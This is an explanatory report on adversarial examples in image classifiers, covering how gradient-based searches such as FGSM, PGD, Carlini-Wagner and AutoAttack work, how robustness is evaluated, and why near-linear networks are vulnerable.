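# Adversarial examples: how a small change to an input gives a wrong answer a high score from a neural network

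## What is an adversarial example, and what does it defeat?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gives an answer a person would reject. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a neural network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda. A program then adds a pattern to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, and the network labels the result a wombat. Researchers have produced such inputs for simple linear models as well as deep networks, and for spam filters and malware detectors as well as image classifiers. Images get most of the attention, partly because anyone can see that the answer is wrong.

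### Pictures, scores and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each number commonly has 256 possible levels. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), so the smallest step between levels is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Papers on adversarial examples often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds photographs, which its best-known version sorts into 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, but networks typically take in a square of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The numbers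 for each image can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so a small change to the image moves the point a short distance.

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every such point. In a neural network the function consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer produces one number per class, a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

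pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Softmax turns these into 88%, 12% and under 1%, and the network's answer is the class with the highest percentage. In this report, a score is any number like these that the model computes and an optimiser can raise.

Training also needs a number for how badly the network did on a given picture, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the cat above, it is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. It would be zero if the network put all its probability on "cat", and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If a slight change to the picture moves the logit for "cat" down to 3.5 and the logit for "dog" up to 4.5, the probability of "cat" drops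 to 27%, the loss rises to 1.3, and the network's answer becomes "dog", at 73%.

Someone who wants to cause such a change on purpose needs to know which pixels to alter and in which direction. The gradient, a list of rates of change, provides this information. During training, the pictures stay fixed while the computer works out how fast the loss would change with each weight, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The search for an adversarial example swaps these roles, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The weights θ stay fixed, and the aim is to find a perturbation δ, the difference between the changed picture and the original x, that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label. This uses the input gradient, which lists how fast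 the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight gradient in training, can compute the input gradient too, so anyone equipped to train the network can also find out which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse.

Without a limit, the search could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and the network would not be making a mistake by answering "dog". Researchers therefore set a budget, written ε, on the size of the perturbation. They measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. The max norm is the size of the largest change to any one value, so a max-norm budget of 0.03 lets every value in the picture change by up to 0.03 at the same time. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

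The max norm and the L2 norm can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. If all 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture move by one step of 1/255, the max norm is 0.004 and the L2 norm is about 1.5. An L2 limit of 1.5 would also allow two of those numbers to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same. Neither norm measures what a person notices. Mądry and colleagues cite small rotations and shifts of the whole picture as natural changes that a norm bound doesn't capture. The norms are popular because they are precise and easy to compute, and when the limit is very small, it is safe to assume that the picture still shows what it showed before.

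### The discovery of 2013

Researchers discovered the problem just after deep networks became the leading method in image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Its five best guesses left out the correct label on 18.9% of the test pictures, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems.

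A year later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could change such a network's answer more or less at will. They took a picture that the network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that would produce the wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. They published photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly next to altered copies, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The copies look the same as the originals. The researchers chose the photographs at random and discarded none afterwards, so the examples were not just a few lucky cases.

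The average distortion over 64 such pictures was 0.0065. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per value, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values in the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Szegedy and colleagues printed the perturbations at ten times their actual strength.

The search succeeded on every picture the researchers tried, for AlexNet and every other network they studied. One of these networks had about a billion adjustable numbers and had been trained without labels on about ten million images from YouTube. The researchers added a simple car detector on top of it, and after tiny changes to the pictures, the detector no longer recognised the cars. On MNIST, the search even worked against linear classifiers, which have no intermediate layers.

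Researchers already knew that networks made mistakes, for instance on odd camera angles or partly hidden objects. Szegedy and colleagues stated and refuted the assumption that a network will still give the correct class a high probability when a picture it has learned is changed very slightly. The assumption seems obvious, because a change that nobody can see does not normally turn one object into another. They could not explain why it failed in networks that did so well on unseen photographs. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so that a test set hardly ever contains one, and yet lie close to virtually every picture.

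### Direction matters more than size

The MNIST experiments show that these networks were vulnerable to particular perturbations, not to every disturbance of that size. Perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a network with two intermediate layers of 200 units. For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the digits, changing each pixel by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is the entire distance from black to white. A person can hardly read the resulting digits, but accuracy on them was still 51%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing among ten digits.

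The caption that reports the 51% does not identify the network that produced it, so the comparison between the two numbers is somewhat loose. The paper also includes a tighter comparison, using two small networks that made no errors on their training digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other raised the error rate to 100%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in either. At 0.3, roughly five times the adversarial distortion, noise caused errors on 5% of the digits in one network and 4.3% in the other.

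Random noise has little effect because it has no preferred direction. Some of the pixel changes push the picture towards a wrong answer and about as many push it away, so their effects mostly cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes this using the dot product, which measures how far one list of changes lines up with another. The expected dot product between such noise and any fixed direction is zero.

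An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each pixel has an L2 length of about 28, the square root of 784, but it typically moves the image by only about 1 along any single direction chosen in advance. A perturbation with a distortion of 0.06 has an L2 length of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7, all of it along the direction the search found. The faint perturbation therefore usually moves the image further in that direction than the noise does, even though the noise makes the digit illegible.

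This is also why the problem is easy to miss. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture is unlikely to find. An engineer who tests a network by adding random noise, even a lot of it, learns little about whether a deliberate search would find an adversarial example.

Deliberate searches of this kind are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, then used gradients to attack both linear and non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. They found that adding five to ten keywords to a malicious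 PDF file almost always got it past a linear detector.

### The score and the outside criterion

Each of these cases involves a score, such as the 88% for "cat", and an outside criterion that the score is meant to track. For photographs, the outside criterion is what a careful person would say the picture shows. People supply the labels for training and testing, so a good network's scores mostly agree with the outside criterion on ordinary photographs, and it is natural to treat a high score as evidence of what is in the picture. An adversarial example defeats that inference by raising the score for an answer that is wrong by the outside criterion.

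Petersen and Zech build both judgements into their formal definition. They write h for the trained classifier and g for the "ground truth", which they interpret as how a human would classify the input. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example to x, with perturbation δ (here a size), if it meets three conditions:

1. The distance between x and x′, by some stated norm, is at most δ.
2. g gives x and x′ the same label, and that label is a real class, not "irrelevant".
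3. h agrees with g on x and disagrees with g on x′.

The second condition excludes changes that alter the correct answer. A few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a network that then answers "8" is right. The third excludes ordinary mistakes, where the network already had the original wrong. The definition is hard to apply because nobody has a program that computes g. If anyone did, they could use it in place of the network. Researchers work around this by keeping the budget so small that a person's answer could not plausibly have changed, which works well for invisible perturbations and less well as the budget grows.

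An experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows how a classifier's label can differ from what a person sees. They used the gradient to alter a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. When the search followed only the classifier's output, the classifier reliably answered "7", but the image only weakly resembled one. They then added a term to the objective that rewarded closeness to genuine examples of 7. This search lowered the classifier's output for "3" more slowly, but it ended with an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits. The classifier's output alone had not favoured resemblance to a 7, or at least not strongly enough.

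The terms "attack" and "adversary" come from computer security, where people such as spammers have something to gain, but adversarial examples do not depend on anyone's ill will. The program that made the ostrich pictures contained no description of an ostrich and no theory of what people overlook. It raised the ostrich score while keeping the change to each picture small, and drawing an ostrich would have taken a larger change. Mądry and colleagues trace adversarial examples to a disconnect between what people explicitly optimise a model to do and what they expect it to learn along the way. Standard training lowers the average loss on ordinary pictures, but it does not require the model to do well on pictures that a search has selected for their effect on the score. Finding such pictures takes only an optimiser, a score to follow, and some freedom to vary the input.

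## How is such a perturbation found?

The search behind the ostrich pictures is an optimisation problem. With x for the picture, r for the perturbation and l for the wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues set out to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f(x + r) is the network's answer, ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change, and m is the number of values in the picture.

The trouble is the condition f(x + r) = l. The answer either is l or isn't, and for almost any picture a tiny change to one pixel leaves it exactly as it was. The rate of change is therefore zero, and the gradient offers no direction to move in. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a loss, which does change smoothly:

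minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

In this penalty form of the problem, the loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the other term penalises large changes. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is very high, the best solution is to leave the picture alone, and if c is close to zero, the search changes the picture more than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c, looking for the smallest change that still produced the label l. For each value they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, this would give the exact answer. A network's loss is not convex, so the perturbation found is small but not provably the smallest.

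This is a targeted search, because the person running it picks the wrong label in advance. It lowers the loss for that label. An untargeted search accepts any wrong answer, so it raises the loss for the correct label instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the untargeted search as a substitute for trying every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. It needs less computation but is often less accurate. Both searches work like training, except that they keep the weights fixed and change the pixels.

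### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was too slow to run on large numbers of pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues developed a much faster method by limiting the size of the change and looking for the largest increase in loss within that limit. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based searches into the same two families: minimum-norm searches, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, and fixed-budget searches, which look for the largest error within a given ε.

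The derivation takes three lines. Write g for the input gradient and gᵢ for its entry for pixel value i. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₘδₘ.

This step is called linearising, because it replaces a curved function with a straight one. The max norm allows each δᵢ to be anything from −ε to +ε, whatever the other pixels do, so each term can be maximised separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Hence

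δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

Suppose a picture has only three values, the gradient of the loss with respect to them is 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.03. The method changes the values by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.078. The third value hardly affects the loss, but it still moves by the full 0.03 because the max norm limits each value separately. An L2 limit would apply to the combined change, and the best linear step would then be proportional to the gradient.

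The method requires one run of backpropagation per picture. A single step is often enough because networks behave almost linearly over such short distances, so the effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes on the score add up.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier with no intermediate layers got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, got 87.15% wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

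On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by pointing out that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the range from black to white and can't be compared directly with the budgets in later papers. The same paper's ImageNet photograph is a better example of an invisible change. The network's answer changed with an ε of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

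For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation in the max-norm box, because the model is a linear classifier for two classes. When the step was applied to the inputs of a model that told 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, again at ε = 0.25.

### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the linear approximation is only good close to the original picture. By the time every pixel has moved by ε, some of the gradient's signs may have changed, and a step computed at the start is then pushing some pixels the wrong way. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard method under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. ("Descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its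 negative.) It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project: if a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest value that the budget allows.
4. Clip: if a value is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
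5. Repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255, or eight levels and two levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Take a pixel value that was originally at level 100. The budget lets it range from 92 to 108. Say the random start puts it at 105, and the gradient's sign is positive twice and then negative:

| Step | Level before | Sign of gradient | After the move | After projection |
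|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | − | 106 | 106 |

The sign can flip at the third step because the other 3,071 values have also changed, which alters how this one affects the network's output. The fast gradient sign method would have computed the sign once, at level 100, and gone straight to 92 or 108. Clipping has no effect in this example, but it would for a value that started at 251, because the budget alone would allow levels up to 259 and the maximum is 255.

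The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the perturbation budget were the same each time, so the 56.1% figure overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points.

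PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other search relying on the gradient of the loss would find a significantly higher loss.

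### The Carlini–Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner worked on the smallest-change problem, and their main question was which quantity the search should follow. They compared seven. The one they settled on uses the logits and not the softmax probabilities. For a target class t it is

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ ).

The inner part is a margin, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and "dog" as the target, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. Once the logits for "cat" and "dog" have moved to 3.5 and 4.5, the margin is −1 and the answer is "dog". The constant κ sets how far the search goes. With κ = 0, f stops falling when the logit for "dog" equals the highest of the others, and from then on the search can improve only by making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 1, f keeps falling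 until the logit for "dog" is 1 above the highest of the others, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

The full problem is to minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ). The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the size, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that produces the target label. They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixel values don't need clipping.

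In a trial on 1,000 MNIST cases with random targets, searches using the margin loss and searches using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, succeeded every time, but the perturbations from cross-entropy were on average about a quarter larger. The margin loss has a bigger advantage on networks where cross-entropy fails altogether. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier searches from 95% to 0.5%, mostly by hiding the gradient, but Carlini and Wagner's search succeeded against it on every image they tried.

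The reason is visible in the formula for the gradient. For a correct class y, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other pᵢ are close to 0. The whole expression is then also close to 0, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. This can happen without the network being any more accurate. For example, multiplying all its logits by 100 leaves every answer the same, but turns 5, 3 and 0 into 500, 300 and 0, which makes the probability of "cat" indistinguishable from 1. An untargeted search on the cross-entropy loss then has no usable gradient, while the margin between the logits still has one.

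In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network from published work. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy search, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under a combination of searches. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective on it.

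### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four searches into AutoAttack, with all their settings fixed in advance. They built it because researchers usually tested their own defences, mostly with PGD, and a poor choice of step size or loss made a defence look stronger than it was.

Two of the four searches are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, the program halves the step and returns to the best picture found so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so the scale of the logits can no longer stall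 the search. This second version is targeted and runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

Targeting helped even though any error counts as a success. Across the networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. On one network, robust accuracy dropped from 48.41% to 35.93%.

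The third search, FAB, belongs to the minimum-norm family. It approximates the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, and looks for the closest point across it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps each one that moves the network's output scores closer to an error. A search can therefore succeed without access to the model's weights. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four searches fail on it.

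Croce and Hein ran the set of four attacks on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases and more than thirty in eight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the full set. On another network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the two gradient searches left accuracy at 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

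The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well on their own CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04%. It was much less reliable for other people's networks, some of which had gradients that didn't help PGD find adversarial examples.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

A failed search for an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures within the budget. A PGD run tries perhaps a hundred of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the accuracy measured after such searches is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger search may find adversarial examples that the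 others missed.

A later attack has also outperformed AutoAttack. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to combine searches and ran the combination on 45 of the leading defences. It found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before for 29 of them.

Some searches fail because of how they are programmed. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, some of which stopped an attack from finishing its run. Different implementations of the same attack also gave significantly different results. Many implementations return the last picture they reached, even when an earlier one was better.

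Ruling out adversarial examples requires a mathematical proof that covers every picture within the budget. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, but Croce and Hein's comparison includes an MNIST network with one. The proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. For most networks nobody has a useful lower bound, so the size of the error is unknown.

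### Standard evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual standard, mainly because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs it on every entry. *VanillaBench*, a 2026 study of how much clean accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, takes its networks from RobustBench and lists the budgets in use: a max norm of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 norm of 0.5 in a separate CIFAR-10 ranking. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which are searches designed for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's own checks suggest that its robust accuracy figure is too high. It aims to report the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

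PGD remains common as a quicker test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses 100 steps of 2/255 by default. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on eleven ImageNet networks at 4/255. Every network's accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, by between 2.3 and 6.0 points. That difference can change a ranking, as one network beat another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. Trimming AutoAttack itself has a smaller effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test pictures, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

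Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single ε. They prefer to find the smallest successful perturbation for each picture and plot robust accuracy against the budget, which shows how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. When they varied ε, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the max-norm ranking. They also assembled new combinations of minimum-norm searches and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks that they hadn't used to choose the combinations. They measured each attack against the best result from any search in their pool, over the whole range of budgets. Under the max norm, their largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 networks, but the margins were small, and AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% of the best result. Under the L2 norm, AutoAttack scored as low as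 93.7% on one network. AutoAttack's max-norm results are therefore close to the best this pool can achieve, though there may be adversarial examples that none of the searches in the pool can find.

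## Why can many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output?

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014 begins with a model much simpler than a neural network, a single linear unit with n inputs. Its gradient is simply its list of weights, w₁ to wₙ, so the best perturbation within a max-norm budget follows the signs of the weights. It changes the output by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

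where m is the average absolute weight. The budget for each pixel is the same however many pixels there are, but the change in the output grows with n.

If the signs are random, the effects of the pixels mostly cancel. The typical change is then only ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which equals εm√n if all the weights have the same magnitude m. In that case, the chosen signs have √n times the effect of random ones.

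For an ImageNet picture, n is 150,528 and √n is 388. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, which is one brightness level. The chosen signs change the output by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9, while random signs change it by about 0.015. Suppose also that the model has two classes and turns its output s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A picture with an output of −2.94 has a probability of 5%. The chosen perturbation raises the output to 2.96 and the probability to 95%, while a typical random one leaves the probability at 5%. Both perturbations change every value by one level, so a person wouldn't see either of them.

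Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards any difference finer than one level, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of changes that small. A linear unit does so because its output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs. They compare this to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. The hidden message here is the pattern that lines up with the weights, and the unit responds to it even if other patterns in the picture are far stronger.

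The same calculation works for other norms, and for any model whose loss is close to linear near the picture. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state that, to a first approximation, the best perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. The dual of the max norm is the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, and the L2 norm is its own dual. In the ImageNet example, the sign perturbation has an L2 length of 388/255, or 1.52, and the weights have an L2 norm of 0.01 × 388, or 3.88. Their product is again 5.9, because the weights are all the same size. If the weights were unequal, a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.52 could change the output more than the sign perturbation does, by concentrating on the pixels with the largest weights.

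### Are networks linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a deep network, though not itself a linear unit, behaves enough like one for many tiny changes to add up in the same way. Engineers favour units built from straight pieces because they are easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When engineers use curved units, they usually try to keep the inputs in the range where the curve is nearly straight.

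The paper's most direct evidence is a plot of a maxout network's ten logits for an MNIST picture of a 4 with the sign pattern added at many different strengths. The logits followed lines made of a few straight pieces, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, although the plot covers only one digit and one network.

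Logistic regression is a cleaner test because the linear calculation is exact for it. The 99% error rate on 3s and 7s came from one fixed pattern, which was added to the digits of one class and subtracted from those of the other. This perturbation lowers the score for the correct answer by the same amount for every digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial-basis-function network, which is far from linear. It gives a high output only near a stored centre, and the output fades with distance in every direction. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network's confidence in its mistakes had been close to 100%. This difference supports the linear explanation of why the errors are so confident. It is weaker evidence about why the errors occur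 at all, since the radial-basis network still misclassified more than half the digits. That network was also a weak classifier, and the researchers could not train deeper versions well enough to make a fair comparison.

Two further experiments count against rival explanations. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% of the digits wrong when the perturbation targeted the whole ensemble. If the errors came from flaws particular to each network, averaging the networks should have removed most of them. A maxout network trained with +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel still got 86.2% of the perturbed digits wrong, though this training should have helped if the network only lacked practice with noisy pictures. The result would make sense if random noise moves the picture very little in the direction that matters.

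*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a small step along the gradient can change the sign of the output in networks with random weights. The input has n values and length √n, and the weights are scaled so that the output has a size of about 1. The gradient then also has a length of about 1, so if it stayed constant, a step of length about 1 along it would be enough to change the sign. The paper proves that the gradient stays nearly constant until the step is comparable in length to the input. For an ImageNet-sized input, the step needed is roughly 1/388 of the input's length. The proof covers any width that is not exponentially large in n. In simulations with up to six hidden layers, one gradient step was also enough to flip essentially every input once the network was large enough.

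*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the proof to networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. If the depth grows fast enough with n, however, a random network computes nearly the same output for every input, so a small change to the input does not flip the output's sign. Both proofs apply to networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain as close to linear.

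### How fast does the effect grow with the number of inputs?

Doubling the number of inputs doubles εmn only if m stays the same, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks as n grows. Engineers start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals from becoming too large or too small as they pass through the layers. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, so εmn becomes ε√n. In the ImageNet example, the weights are then 0.0026 instead of 0.01. Changing the inputs by one brightness level now changes the output by 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to only 19%, and changing them by two levels raises it to 52%.

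Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √n growth holds for a wide class of deep networks at the start of training. They assume that:

- a ReLU follows every unit after the input and blocks half of what reaches it, independently of the weights;
- the units form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice;
- the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
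- weights in different layers are independent, and different weights in the same unit are uncorrelated;
- every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is exactly true for fully connected networks and nearly true for convolutional ones.

The proof writes the rate at which a logit changes with a pixel as a sum over all the routes from that pixel to the logit, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. When this sum is squared and averaged, the products of different routes cancel, leaving one squared term for each route. That term contains a factor of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron for each weight, and a factor of ½ for each ReLU. Adding up the terms for all the routes cancels these factors except for 1/n, where n is the number of pixels. Each entry of the gradient therefore has a size of about 1/√n whatever the architecture, and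 the sum of the n absolute values grows as √n.

These assumptions fail once training has changed the weights, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information and so doesn't make the task harder. They then trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient and the networks' vulnerability still grew in proportion to √n, but clean accuracy was the same at every size. Training on PGD perturbations reduced the growth and, at high strength, removed it but lowered accuracy somewhat.

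The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and are common in modern designs. It also doesn't apply to layers that average neighbouring values. In theory, averaging could make the gradient independent of n. In practice, it made trained networks more robust, but less than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times larger after training than before it.

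### Does the success of many-step attacks refute the explanation?

PGD finds perturbations that raise the loss more than those found by the fast gradient sign method. This would be impossible if the loss were exactly linear within the budget, because the fast gradient sign method would then find the worst perturbation in one step. Salvatore and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the linear explanation. Bubeck and colleagues add that networks trained to resist one-step attacks can still be vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that this is still hard to explain theoretically.

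Curvature seems to add to the damage without being its main source. Even on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations, a single step lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as twenty steps of PGD did.

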